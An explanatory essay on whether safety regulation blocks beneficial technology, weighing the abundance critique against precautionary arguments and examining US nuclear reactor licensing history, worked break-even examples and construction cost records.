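# Can safety regulation block beneficial technology? The abundance critique and its evidence

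## The claim and the background it needs

Safety regulation is the set of rules governments use to limit the harm that products, buildings and machines do to people. Much of it requires approval in advance. A company may not sell a new drug, and a utility may not start a reactor, until an official has agreed that the risk is low enough. This delay can cause harm if the new technology would have replaced something more dangerous, because people continue to be hurt by the old one in the meantime. *Regulatory overshoot* means safety regulation strict enough that the benefits it prevents exceed the harms it averts. The *abundance critique* is the wider argument that rules and procedures in rich countries stop too much useful building and deployment. Its best-known statement is *Abundance*, by the journalists Klein and Thompson (2025).

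Suppose, using invented numbers, that smoke from a coal plant kills ten people a year and a replacement would kill one. A safety rule would cut the replacement's toll to one death per decade, but complying takes time, and the coal plant runs meanwhile. Over forty years, the replacement without the rule kills 40 people. With the rule and a five-year delay, coal kills 50 and the replacement three or four, so the rule leads to about 14 more deaths. With a three-year delay, the total drops to about 34, so the same rule saves about six lives. Whether a rule does more harm than good can't be determined from its text alone, because it depends on what the rule delays, for how long, and what people use instead.

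The worry is about as old as commercial nuclear power, which supplies most of the evidence. In 1955, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the first US nuclear regulator, feared that the new technology would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation" (quoted in Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, 2026).

### Three complaints under one name

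People who make the argument tend to slide between three different complaints.

One is that a standard demands more safety than it is worth. Nordhaus (2023), in *American Nuclear Energy Expansion*, told a House subcommittee that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over from the AEC in 1975, holds reactors to far tighter cancer-risk limits than the Environmental Protection Agency sets for toxic air pollution. Writers at C3 News Magazine, an advocacy outlet, put the price of "nuclear-grade" steel and concrete at up to 50 times that of identical commercial material. (The word "identical" is carrying a lot there, since part of what the buyer pays for is proof that the steel is what the label says it is.)

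Another complaint is that the approval procedure takes too long or gives opponents too many chances to sue, even if the standard itself is sensible. Adler (2026), in *Book Review*, describes Cape Wind, a 130-turbine wind farm that a developer proposed in 2001 for Nantucket Sound, off Massachusetts. Officials expected to finish the approvals in 36 months. They published the final environmental study in 2009 and the decision on a supplement to it in 2017, and the developer gave up after 16 years of filings and lawsuits.

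Governments also block technology through bans and closures. Klein and Thompson complain that liberal states have shut down nuclear plants, which emit no carbon. One US county in five bans or heavily restricts solar projects, wind projects or both, according to NRDC's *How to Build an Affordable Energy Future* (2026).

The remedies differ. Relaxing a radiation limit would not have helped Cape Wind, and the limit stays the same if regulators cancel an uncontested hearing. The evidence differs too. When a state closes a working plant, researchers can compare the fuel burned for electricity before and after. An overly strict standard mostly keeps plants from being ordered, which is much harder to measure.

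### Who makes the argument

*Abundance* came out in March 2025, but both its authors had been arguing for several years, under the label of supply-side progressivism, that the left should make housing, energy and medicine plentiful as well as give people money to buy them. Safety rules are only one of their targets. They think the environmental laws of the 1970s answered a real problem but now block the clean-energy projects needed to address climate change. They note that the United States started and finished only three nuclear reactors between 1973 and 2024, and they blame a failure "of the federal government to properly weigh risk". In the book's introduction, where that line appears, their only evidence for it is the reactor count.

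Nordhaus, who founded the Breakthrough Institute, a California research group that favours technological answers to environmental problems, states the claim more exactly. He argues that the NRC considers the harm that nuclear power might do but never the harm of going without it. He attributes 200,000 excess deaths a year in the United States to conventional air pollution, and a "substantial share" of those to electricity generation. He concludes that a regulator with so narrow a view will predictably make public health worse, to the extent that NRC standards have constrained nuclear power or raised its cost. He believes they have, and most of the dispute is about whether he is right.

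Congress and the president have since adopted much of this reasoning. Longstreth and colleagues describe how Congress used the ADVANCE Act of 2024 to make the NRC state in its mission that it would not unnecessarily limit the safe use of nuclear energy. In Executive Order 14300, issued in May 2025, President Trump accused the agency of "ignoring the reality that substitute forms of energy production also carry risk" and ordered a wholesale revision of its regulations. More than 25 rulemakings followed.

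Free-market writers make the same comparison more bluntly. The economist John Cochrane (2021) wrote of American nuclear power, "Regulation killed this industry." In *Streamline US Nuclear Regulation for Energy Abundance*, a brief for the Abundance Institute, Smith (2025) accuses regulators of a "nirvana fallacy", judging reactors against a risk-free energy source. He asks Congress to press states to lift their bans on nuclear power, and to fix the rules before it considers any subsidy.

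Abundance advocates disagree about what government should do. Teles (2025), in *Varieties of Abundance*, sorts the movement into six camps, ranging from "Red Plenty", socialists who want public works built with union labour, to "Dark Abundance", a technology-minded part of the right that would replace existing institutions wholesale. He thinks all six want more supply, and officials with more discretion and fewer procedures to follow. Bourne and Miller (2025), in *Libertarianism Is the True Abundance Ideology*, object that he leaves out libertarians. They say every camp on his list wants reform so that the state can reach goals it has already picked, whereas libertarians want people in markets to choose the goals as well. This split affects what reformers ask of safety regulators. A reformer who wants a capable state may ask for a better-staffed NRC that decides faster, while one who wants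 less regulation may ask for an NRC with fewer matters to decide. Longstreth and colleagues take the first approach, and would also pay for licensing out of general taxes instead of applicants' fees.

### Who opposes it

The precautionary principle, which has weak and strong versions, holds that governments may act against a suspected danger before anyone has proved it. Its defenders also point to how dangerous building was before safety rules. In *An Abundant Blindspot*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Watkins (2025) acknowledges that the Hoover Dam took only about five years to build but notes that scores of workers died on the project.

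Watkins's main objection is that the book is "a detailed indictment of the wrong suspect". He blames companies that profit from scarcity. As proof he cites Congress's repeal of much of the recent federal support for clean energy, which had nothing to do with red tape. The campaign group Food & Water Watch likewise sees the book's remedy as a continuation of the free-market economics that caused the problem. Watkins's example shows that money and politics can stop construction, but it doesn't settle whether procedure also stops some.

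The leader of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), one of the main US environmental groups, concedes more. The essay describes an energy system rigged in favour of polluters, but one of its best examples is about a lack of public authority. A federal commission can approve an interstate gas pipeline, but no agency can do the same for an interstate power line, so any state or locality on the route can in effect veto it. On that account, the remedy is stronger federal authority. The essay also urges environmentalists to take seriously the law professor Nicholas Bagley's charge that progressives put too much faith in procedure, and it records NRDC's support for an early step towards restarting a closed nuclear plant in Iowa. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is therefore about why building is slow and who should pay for speeding it up.

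### How permission works

Governments can deal with a dangerous product before or after it reaches the public. Under a liability system, a firm builds or sells first and pays damages if someone later proves harm. Under pre-market approval, it must first persuade an agency that the product is safe enough. Liability lets some harmful products reach the public, and the victims must sue for compensation. Approval can delay or block products that were safe enough, and the people harmed as a result have nobody to sue, such as someone who breathed coal smoke because a reactor came ten years late. US reactors fall under both systems. An operator needs a licence, and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 pools the industry's insurance and caps what it would owe after an accident.

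Nearly all the reactors now running in the United States were licensed in two steps, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*. The company first applied for a construction permit, submitting a preliminary safety analysis, an environmental report and financial information. As construction neared its end, the company applied for a separate licence to operate the plant. This process had two weaknesses. The NRC issued the construction permit on a preliminary design and did not fully resolve the safety issues until the end, when the owner had already spent most of the money (Reuters Events, *US one-step license gains rely on comprehensive build plan*). Each step was also a legal proceeding that opponents could enter (Lochbaum 2014, *Nuclear Licensing*).

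The wait between construction permit and operating licence could vary by years, even at a single site. Beaver Valley 1, in Pennsylvania, got its permit in 1970 and its licence six years later. Beaver Valley 2 got its permit in 1974 and its licence thirteen years later, in 1987. The Three Mile Island accident happened during that wait, in 1979.

In 1989 the NRC added a combined licence, which settles both questions before construction starts. In March 2026 it finished a third, optional route, Part 53, which *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) describes as less prescriptive than the older two. A prescriptive design standard specifies which equipment the builder must install, while a performance-based standard sets the required result and leaves the method to the builder. The difference matters most for unfamiliar designs. One witness told a Senate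 subcommittee in 2016 that judging advanced reactors by the existing rules was like judging electric cars by the specifications for catalytic converters. Besides setting fixed dose limits, the NRC expects operators to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), on the assumption that no dose is entirely safe.

Standards also change while a plant is being built. A *backfit* is a new requirement that the regulator applies to a plant already licensed or under construction. Its cost depends heavily on timing, because tearing out finished pipework costs far more than changing a drawing. Since the 1980s, NRC staff have had to show that a backfit would improve safety substantially and that the improvement justifies the cost. The main exception is for changes needed to ensure adequate protection.

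The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major decision before they make it, but it sets no safety limits and doesn't require them to choose the cleanest option. For a full environmental impact statement, an agency sets the scope, publishes a draft, takes comments, responds to them and issues a final version. NEPA can cause delay because this work takes time and opponents can challenge it in court. In 1971, a federal appeals court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission must do such an analysis for each licensing decision. Longstreth and colleagues report that the decisions pending at the time took about two years longer.

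These burdens affect cost figures differently. Analysts usually compare reactors by *overnight cost*, which excludes interest during construction, as if the plant were built overnight. Suppose a plant has an overnight cost of $6 billion, spent evenly over construction and borrowed at 8 per cent. With interest, it costs its owner about $7.3 billion if it takes five years to build and about $9 billion if it takes ten, but the overnight cost is the same. A stricter design standard raises the overnight cost directly, while pure delay raises it only when crews stand idle or redo their work. A study of overnight costs can therefore miss much of the expense that slow procedure adds.

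Raw totals are also misleading because they ignore reactor size. Smith contrasts Connecticut Yankee, which took five years and cost $1 billion in today's money, with the two newest reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, which took 14 years and cost more than $30 billion. But each Vogtle reactor is nearly twice the size of Connecticut Yankee. Adjusting for total size reduces the cost gap from thirtyfold to about eightfold. That is still enormous, and the adjustment doesn't show how much of the remaining gap is due to interest and how much to regulation.

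### What the critique has to show

To establish that safety regulation has done net harm, a critic has to show that regulation caused the lost deployment. *A Nuclear Renaissance?*, in The New Atlantis, offers a different explanation from Cochrane's for the 1970s, which is that utilities stopped ordering reactors once they learned what they really cost. Westinghouse and General Electric took 115 orders from 1970 to 1974 and only 13 from 1975 to 1978, before the Three Mile Island accident. But regulation may be why the costs were high. The revival of the 2000s fits the critique less well. By 2010 utilities had applied to build 28 reactors, but construction began on only four. Longstreth and colleagues list regulatory practices among the reasons, along with a recession, cheap shale gas, a shrunken supply chain and the Fukushima accident.

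The critic also has to show that the loss outweighed the safety gained. This requires estimating the harm done by whatever people used instead and the number of accidents the rules prevented, which leave no record. Nordhaus relies on the industry's good safety history, but one would expect a good history whether the rules were needless or effective.

Finally, a better rule must have been available. Writers at the Center on Global Energy Policy think well-designed reform can make the NRC faster and safer by focusing its effort where the risk is. Longstreth and colleagues, who favour reform, warn that going too far could undermine the public confidence in nuclear power that investors depend on. They give the example of Fermi 1, a reactor about 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC granted it a construction permit in 1956, although the agency's own safety advisers had found too little information to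 conclude that the plant could run safely. Part of the fuel later melted. No radiation escaped, but the accident became the subject of a book that the industry's opponents could cite, *We Almost Lost Detroit*.

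## When theory says a safety rule does more harm than good

The AEC approved Fermi 1 when its own advisers could not conclude that the reactor was safe. If they were right to worry, the permit was a *false negative*, which in safety regulation means allowing something that was not safe enough. A *false positive* is the opposite mistake, restricting something that was safe enough. Both terms come from statistics, where a test on a fixed set of data can reduce one kind of error only by producing more of the other. Similarly, an agency that demands more proof before it approves a drug will stop more bad drugs and also more good ones. It can reduce both kinds of error only with better evidence, which takes time to collect.

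According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, scientists guard mainly against false positives, because a false finding distorts later research. Some philosophers want regulators to guard more against false negatives, since wrongly treating a substance as safe can be disastrous. That is sensible when a false positive does little harm, as with an unnecessary warning label, but harder to defend when a false positive also leads to deaths.

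### Why officials fear one mistake more

People injured by a bad drug can testify to a legislature and talk to reporters, but people who die because a good drug came three years late usually never learn that it would have helped. Officials therefore hear a great deal about the mistake of approving bad drugs and almost nothing about the mistake of delaying good ones.

The public's psychology adds to this. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, points out that people dislike losses far more than they like equal gains, so a new harm bothers them more than a benefit they never received. They also worry most about dangers that come easily to mind, which is why air travel causes more public concern than heat waves. Sunstein is describing ordinary people, but their biases can influence agencies because agencies answer to politicians, who answer to voters.

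Uneven blame can lead an official to block a product that would probably save lives. Suppose that wrongly approving a product would cause 100 deaths and wrongly blocking it would also cause 100. An official who counted both equally would block it only if it was more likely than not to be dangerous. An official who wanted to minimise blame, and got a tenth as much for deaths from blocking as for deaths from approval, would block it if the chance of danger was above about 9 per cent. At a 10 per cent chance, this official would block the product, preventing 10 expected deaths but causing 90.

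Over decades, the same incentives make rules accumulate, which critics call the *regulatory ratchet*. Agencies add requirements after an accident or a court ruling, but no comparable event leads them to remove any. An official who proposed dropping a rule would help people nobody can identify, and would be blamed if the rule might have prevented the next accident. Companies don't always push for repeal either, because a firm that has already paid to comply would recover little of that money, and the rule hinders new competitors.

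An agency that learned something true from every accident would also add rules and seldom drop them, so a growing rulebook doesn't prove that the ratchet is at work. Telling the two apart would require checking whether the later rules still added much safety for their cost, and whether officials relaxed a rule when research showed the danger to be smaller than they had thought. The test that NRC staff have had to apply to backfits since the 1980s makes it harder to add a rule but gives nobody a reason to remove an old one.

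The philosopher Daniel Steel thinks political pressure mostly leads to too little precaution. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that governments tend to delay regulation when an influential party stands to make money soon and the possible harm is uncertain or far off. He also examined alleged cases of excessive precaution and found that often no regulation had followed. Steel and the critics of regulation may both be right, about different products. The maker of something already on sale, such as asbestos, has customers and profits to defend, while the people who would benefit from an unbuilt reactor mostly don't know that they would. We would then expect too little caution about old hazards and too much about new ones, which is roughly what critics say about coal and nuclear power.

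### Safety as something people learn

Four days after the Three Mile Island accident, the political scientist Wildavsky (1979) wrote *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist*. He argued that the accident did not refute the view that society had become too afraid of risk, even if it seemed to. He thought engineers make a technology safe by building it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. First models are rarely reliable, and if nobody may try anything without a guarantee against error, nobody gets the chance to improve on them. In his view, the steam engine could not have offered such a guarantee. In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky (1988) expanded this argument into a general theory of how taking risks makes life safer.

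The letter distinguishes two ways to cope with danger. *Anticipation* means preventing harm before it happens, and *resilience* means being able to recover from harm nobody foresaw. Wildavsky wanted a balance, with anticipation reserved for the likeliest or worst dangers. Guarding against every conceivable danger uses up resources that people would need to recover from the unexpected ones. It also raises costs until small organisations can't compete, which concentrates the risk in a few large ones. A rule could therefore make accidents rarer but more severe. His remedy was variety, so although he held "no brief" for nuclear power, he said he would want to limit it only if it looked likely to dominate the energy industry.

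He also worried about what replaces a banned product. A ban on a chemical with low toxicity and a long record of use may bring in one that people know much less about, according to the website Contemporary Thinkers' summary of his argument. He also believed that "wealthier is healthier", a phrase listed among his lessons in *Risks in the Modern World*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group. If safety spending makes energy more expensive, it harms poor people's health as well as their finances.

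This theory works best when failures are small, quick and easy to trace. A faulty valve shows up within months, and the next plant gets a better one. But if a chemical causes cancer after twenty years, it may reach millions of people before anyone discovers the harm. The people who suffer from the trial may also not be the ones who gain from it. Wildavsky concedes part of this when he writes that if experience is unsafe, "only theory is left". Nuclear power is a mixed case. Most of its failures are minor faults that operators can learn from, and a country that rarely builds reactors gets little practice at building them, but nobody wants to learn by trial from the failure people fear most.

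### Danger on both sides

Sunstein, a law professor, objects on logical grounds to strong versions of the precautionary principle, but not to weak ones. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a weak version, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The strong version, as he defines it, calls for strict rules on anything that might plausibly harm people or nature, even when the evidence is speculative and the expense is great.

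His complaint about the strong version is that it gives no direction at all. Every course of action carries some possible risk, including doing nothing, so the principle forbids all of them. Long testing of a new drug protects people from a bad one and also keeps a good one from patients who need it. A ban on nuclear power removes the risk of a meltdown but probably means burning more fossil fuel. The second case is a *risk-risk trade-off*, in which reducing one danger raises another. (Japan's reactor shutdown after the Fukushima accident offers a test. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, estimate that dearer electricity caused at least 1,280 deaths in 21 cities.)

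Limiting arsenic in drinking water could leave some people with worse water. The US Environmental Protection Agency proposed cutting the legal limit from 50 parts per billion to 10, at a cost of more than $200 million a year. Sunstein reports that the change might save as few as five lives a year or more than a hundred. But the head of the agency said that in parts of the West and Midwest, the cost of removing arsenic had already forced water companies to close, and that their customers had then dug wells and got worse water.

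Many people find the strong precautionary principle useful, which is odd if it forbids everything. Sunstein thinks it seems to give them an answer only because they look at one risk and overlook the others. He notes that Europe has been stricter than the United States about hormones in beef, while the United States has been stricter about mad cow disease, so neither is more cautious about every risk.

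Defenders of the precautionary principle call this a straw man. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Randall replies that most versions apply only to severe dangers, and that the risks of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. Steel adds a consistency test, under which a version of the principle is usable only if it doesn't also forbid the precaution it recommends. A version triggered by any avoidable death would fail, because it would forbid both the reactor and the coal plant. One triggered only by accidents with a very high death toll might restrict the reactor but allow the coal plant, and so pass. The test keeps the principle from forbidding every option, but whoever sets the trigger still has to decide how many ordinary deaths from coal smoke to accept to avoid a rare disaster.

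### One number can reverse the verdict

A hypothetical safety rule keeps a new power plant from opening. The plant would produce 10 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year, about as much as one large reactor, and would kill an expected two people a year. Without the plant, people get the same electricity from an older source that causes five deaths per TWh, or 50 a year. The rule prevents two deaths a year but leads to 50, a net loss of 48 lives a year.

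Now suppose the plant also has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill a million people, a toll far above mainstream estimates for any reactor accident so far. That adds 100 expected deaths a year. The rule now prevents 102 expected deaths a year and leads to 50, so it saves a net 52 lives a year instead of doing more harm than good.

In general, such a rule saves lives when

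*b + pN > Ed*

where *b* is the number of routine deaths it prevents each year, *p* the yearly probability of the accident, *N* the number the accident would kill, *E* the electricity that has to come from elsewhere and *d* the deaths per TWh from that other source. The break-even probability is (*Ed* − *b*)/*N*. Here it comes to 48 in a million, or about 1 in 21,000 a year. Above that the rule saves lives, and below it the rule costs them.

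If the accident would kill 100,000 people, the break-even rises to about 1 in 2,100. If the older source caused only half a death per TWh, it falls to about 1 in 330,000, so the rule is easier to justify when the older source is cleaner.

Researchers can roughly measure deaths from air pollution, but they cannot measure whether a plant's yearly chance of the accident is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 40,000. Ruling out a chance of 1 in 21,000 with 95 per cent confidence from experience alone would take about 62,000 years of plant operation without the accident, or more than 150 years with 400 identical plants running. Engineers instead estimate the chance by working out which combinations of failures could cause the accident and how likely each is, but this method misses any combination nobody thought of. Two people could agree about everything anyone has observed and still disagree about the rule,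 because one believes the chance is 1 in 10,000 and the other believes it is 1 in 100,000.

They might also disagree about whether expected deaths are the right measure. Sunstein notes that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1 per cent chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs slightly less on average. If a society minds each death in a catastrophe twice as much as a death from smoke, the break-even probability halves, to about 1 in 42,000.

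### Who has to prove what

When neither side can show how likely harm is, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Weak versions of the precautionary principle amount only to the claim that uncertainty is not a good excuse for doing nothing. Sunstein calls that a truism, useful mainly against companies that demand proof of harm before anyone regulates them. Steel answers that it has real consequences. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks it rules out any decision method that needs probabilities when nobody has them, which would often include cost-benefit analysis.

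A further step is to require developers to show that their products are safe, as the 1998 Wingspread statement by a group of scientists, lawyers and activists does. Sunstein, in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, counts this requirement as a mark of the strong version of the precautionary principle. Defenders see it as less drastic, because the developer has to meet only a set standard of evidence, not prove absolute safety. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri gives what may be the best reason for the requirement, which is that a company has a motive to study its product if it must demonstrate safety, but a motive not to if it may sell until somebody proves harm.

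In the invented example, however, the burden of proof determines whether the plant opens. It stays closed if the developer has to show that the chance of the accident is below 1 in 21,000, and it opens if opponents have to show that the chance is above that. Who should bear the burden is partly a moral question. Some philosophers argue that a government's duty not to harm its people is stronger than its duty to do them good, which would justify accepting more false positives. But coal smoke also harms people, and it comes from plants that governments permit, so a government that blocks the replacement may be failing in that duty too.

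### The value of waiting

A different defence of precaution comes from economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a proposal to develop wild land. The owner can always build later, but can't restore the land after building. If more information about the land's value will arrive later, waiting has an additional value, which economists call *quasi-option value*. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, explain that this holds even for a decision-maker who isn't averse to risk. Someone who relies on today's best estimate and ignores what they might learn undervalues the choice they could later undo.

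The power plant shows how large this value might be. Suppose there is an even chance that the design has a hidden flaw. With the flaw, the accident has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year, and the rule saves 52 lives a year. Without it, the accident can't happen, and the rule leads to 48 extra deaths a year. Keeping the rule for 40 years saves only 80 lives on average, compared with letting the plant run for that time. But if a study will settle the question after five years, keeping the rule until then and dropping it if the design is sound saves about 920, nearly all from being able to act on the result.

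The strength of this case for caution depends on which choice is irreversible. A regulator could let the plant open, run the same study and close the plant if the study found the flaw. By the same calculation, that saves about 910 lives, almost as many as waiting, even after counting the risk of an accident in the meantime. Waiting is far better only if the plant can't be closed or repaired once it opens. If five years without orders would bankrupt the only firm able to build the plant, the rule becomes the irreversible choice. Its average saving then falls back to 80 lives, and opening the plant keeps both options available.

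Critics of precaution make this point more generally. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, observes that because time passes, any loss is in a sense irreversible. Finishing the study doesn't undo the 50 deaths a year from the older source. Sunstein notes elsewhere that some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries. Carbon dioxide from a gas plant that ran in place of a reactor will therefore remain even if the reactor is built later. Fisher and Hanemann do allow that failing to act can cause irreversible harm, although they have in mind a failure to control pollution.

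They also assume that information arrives whatever the decision-maker does, either with time or from separate research. That assumption fits a polluted lake better than a new machine. If Wildavsky is right that people learn mostly by building and operating things, a ban stops the information that was supposed to make waiting worthwhile. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* says that if the ignorance can't be resolved, "there is nothing to be gained by delay". Whether waiting helps therefore depends on whether the particular doubt can be resolved without building the technology. Laboratory tests can show how a steel weakens under radiation without a new reactor, but they can't show how a crew will run one.

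### Worst cases and ruin

Some defenders would set probabilities aside when nobody knows them. The simplest way is *maximin*, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. On its own, it leads to strange choices. Suppose one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5. A person following maximin takes the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. In the power plant case, maximin favours the rule even if the chance of the accident is one in a trillion.

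In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed limiting the use of maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he considers maximin reasonable only when people can't assign reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains above the minimum it guarantees, find the worst outcomes of the other options unacceptable, and are considering only realistic threats. Buying insurance fits these conditions, and he thinks the debate about climate policy is largely about whether they hold.

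The power plant meets some of the conditions. Nobody knows how likely a million deaths are, and that outcome is unacceptable. But the gain above the guaranteed minimum is about 1,900 lives over 40 years, and few people would say they care little about that. The fourth condition is also a problem. Hopster finds that scholars on all sides accept that a threat must be a realistic possibility, but it's hard to say what makes a possibility realistic without some idea of how likely it is.

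*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* accepts that unknown probabilities are a real problem but warns against maximin where removing the worst case would impose high risks and costs, eliminate large benefits or create uncertain new risks. Any of these could happen when a country rejects an energy source. *There is no core to precaution* also challenges Gardiner, arguing that no single formula captures what people do when they take sensible precautions. *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019) offers a compromise that gives bad outcomes extra weight without letting them decide everything. This approach often recommends the same policies as the precautionary principle but also counts the costs of precautions.

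Even Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, endorses one precautionary principle for irreversible harm and another for catastrophes. That leaves the two sides arguing about which risks qualify for either one.

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, give the strictest answer. Their principle covers only *ruin*, a loss from which a whole system can't recover, such as human extinction. They treat this harm as infinite because it is permanent, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. They also point out that small risks add up. Someone who takes a 1-in-10,000 chance of ruin 10,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of being ruined, rising to over 99 per cent after 50,000 times.

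That sum assumes the risk never falls. If engineers started with an annual risk of 1 in 10,000 and cut it by 5 per cent every year, the chance of ruin over all future time would be only about 1 in 500. Another problem is that there may be an infinite loss on each side. If going without a technology also adds slightly to the chance of extinction, comparing infinities cannot settle what to do, and Sunstein's paralysis returns. Taleb and colleagues partly avoid this by treating some risks as practically zero, chiefly natural variations of the kind that life on Earth has survived for billions of years. But then they too have to judge which tiny probabilities to take seriously.

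They don't think nuclear power in small amounts meets the condition for ruin. A reactor accident can do great but local damage, which researchers have studied extensively, so they would decide by weighing costs and benefits. (They want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which they think could spread out of control.) By that standard, the invented accident that kills a million people would be terrible but would not count as ruin, and the break-even calculation is a fair way to judge the rule. However, they would invoke the principle against nuclear power "in large quantities", because of dangers nobody has yet seen. They give no figure for how much is too much, which matters because many supporters of nuclear power want much more of it.

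## What reactor cost records show over time and across countries

Unlike the safety rule in the invented example, real reactor rules seldom kept a power plant closed outright. American utilities could still order reactors in the late 1970s, but critics say they stopped because regulation had made reactors too expensive. If so, reactor cost records should show it.

### The American record

*Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) is the best-known collection of those records. It covers 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 per cent of all reactors built worldwide. It reports overnight costs, which exclude interest, per kilowatt of capacity in 2010 dollars to adjust for reactor size and general inflation. Two of the three authors worked at the Breakthrough Institute, which favours nuclear power.

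Costs rose far more in the United States than in the other six countries. Using the same data, *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke 2026) puts US costs at roughly $1,000 per kilowatt in the 1960s and close to $11,000 for the most expensive plants finished after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Plants finished in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, but by the late 1970s construction routinely took 150 to 200 months.

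In the study's most quoted finding, reactors that were under construction at the time of the accident and opened later had a median cost 2.8 times that of reactors finished before it, and they took 2.2 times as long to build. The later reactors made up about a third of the American fleet, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*. Among them, the ones that took longer to build also had higher overnight costs. Overnight costs exclude interest, so interest can't explain the difference. The study interprets this as a sign that licensing, regulatory delays or backfits were raising costs.

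But costs had started to rise before the accident, as the energy researcher Liu points out in a Harvard talk, *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power*. This is the usual objection to blaming the rules that followed. Nordhaus answers it with a court case from eight years before the accident.

### Calvert Cliffs and Three Mile Island

In the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, Nordhaus says that American reactor costs rose in two sudden steps, one in the early 1970s and one in the early 1980s, each after regulators rewrote their requirements. In his view, a ratchet of small additions doesn't really describe this pattern.

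The earlier step followed *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), an appeals-court ruling that made the AEC study the environmental effects of each licensing decision. (Nordhaus mistakenly credits it to the Supreme Court.) The magazine Resources (1971) reported that the AEC had until recently evaluated only radiation hazards. After the ruling, it had to consider other environmental effects even if no opponent raised them at a hearing. Nordhaus says that licensing stopped for two years while the AEC revised its standards. On average, reactors finished under the new rules took over two years longer than those finished before the ruling and cost about 25 per cent more.

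On 28 March 1979, mechanical failure and human error crippled one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, and radioactive material escaped into the air (*Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry*). The NRC estimated that the two million people living within 50 miles received an average dose about a sixth of that from a chest X-ray. The agency suspended all reactor licensing and then issued hundreds of new requirements on containment, fire protection, backup cooling and many other matters. These applied to new plants and to those already running or under construction.

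Calvert Cliffs and Three Mile Island support different complaints about regulation. The Calvert Cliffs ruling concerned environmental procedure, and the court didn't find that reactors were unsafe. The rules that followed Three Mile Island were safety rules. Nordhaus grants a reasonable case that some of them made reactors safer, but he thinks they improved an already very safe technology only at the margin. Cost records can't show whether he is right, because they don't include prevented accidents. Cooper, in *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics*, argues that safety and cost have been in tension throughout the industry's history "for good reason".

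### Other explanations for the rise

Comparing reactors finished before and after an event, such as the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, can make the event appear to have slowed construction even if it had no effect. Suppose utilities had started twenty reactors in 1972, the rules had never changed, and construction had taken anywhere from five to fourteen years. Every reactor finished before the accident would have taken about seven years or less, and every reactor finished later would have taken longer.

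*The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (Benson 2019) describes this problem for Calvert Cliffs, and the same problem affects the 2.8-fold and 2.2-fold figures. Benson avoids it by grouping reactors by when construction began, which a later event cannot change. Studies disagree on whether the accident affected construction times. Csereklyei and colleagues found no statistically significant effect, but *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Benson 2022) found one using a method meant to remove this kind of bias. Not every reactor under construction when the accident happened became slow and expensive. St. Lucie 2, in Florida, took six years and cost $3,100 per kilowatt.

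Many people who accept that costs soared blame the lack of standard designs. The journalist Rogé Karma made this argument in *The Atlantic*, citing the 2016 study and quoting Lovering, its first author, in support. Nordhaus, Lovering's co-author, draws a different lesson from the same numbers. He replies that Westinghouse and General Electric built most American reactors as variations on two basic designs, and that costs climbed in Britain and France even though both countries standardised.

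His point about the two basic designs is weaker than it sounds. Benson describes how General Electric combined several generations of reactor with different containment buildings. The company also offered one model in three vessel sizes, each needing its own safety analysis. About 20 engineering firms then customised the plants for individual utilities.

Standard designs help, but probably not enough to explain the rise in American costs. Benson finds that they take about 10 per cent less time to build. He also calculates, from a study by Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, that costs fall by 10 per cent each time the same engineering firm doubles the number of plants it has built to one design. At that rate, the tenth copy would cost about 30 per cent less than the first. A country that built ten different reactors instead would pay about 40 per cent more for the last one, whereas the median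 cost after the accident was 180 per cent higher. The two explanations also overlap, since a builder can't repeat a design if the regulator keeps changing what it must include.

Weak demand for electricity is another possible explanation. Hultman and Koomey (2013) found that 40 per cent of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident, so the industry was already in trouble. Low demand might also slow construction of the remaining plants, because a utility that doesn't need the power has little reason to hurry. Csereklyei and colleagues found that construction went faster where people expected more economic growth.

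Wages and material prices rose quickly in the 1970s, and correcting for general inflation doesn't remove the part of that rise specific to nuclear construction. Utilities could also recover their costs from customers, which Nordhaus admits made them and their suppliers indifferent to rising costs. He accepts that all of these contributed to higher costs and disputes only the claim that regulation didn't matter much.

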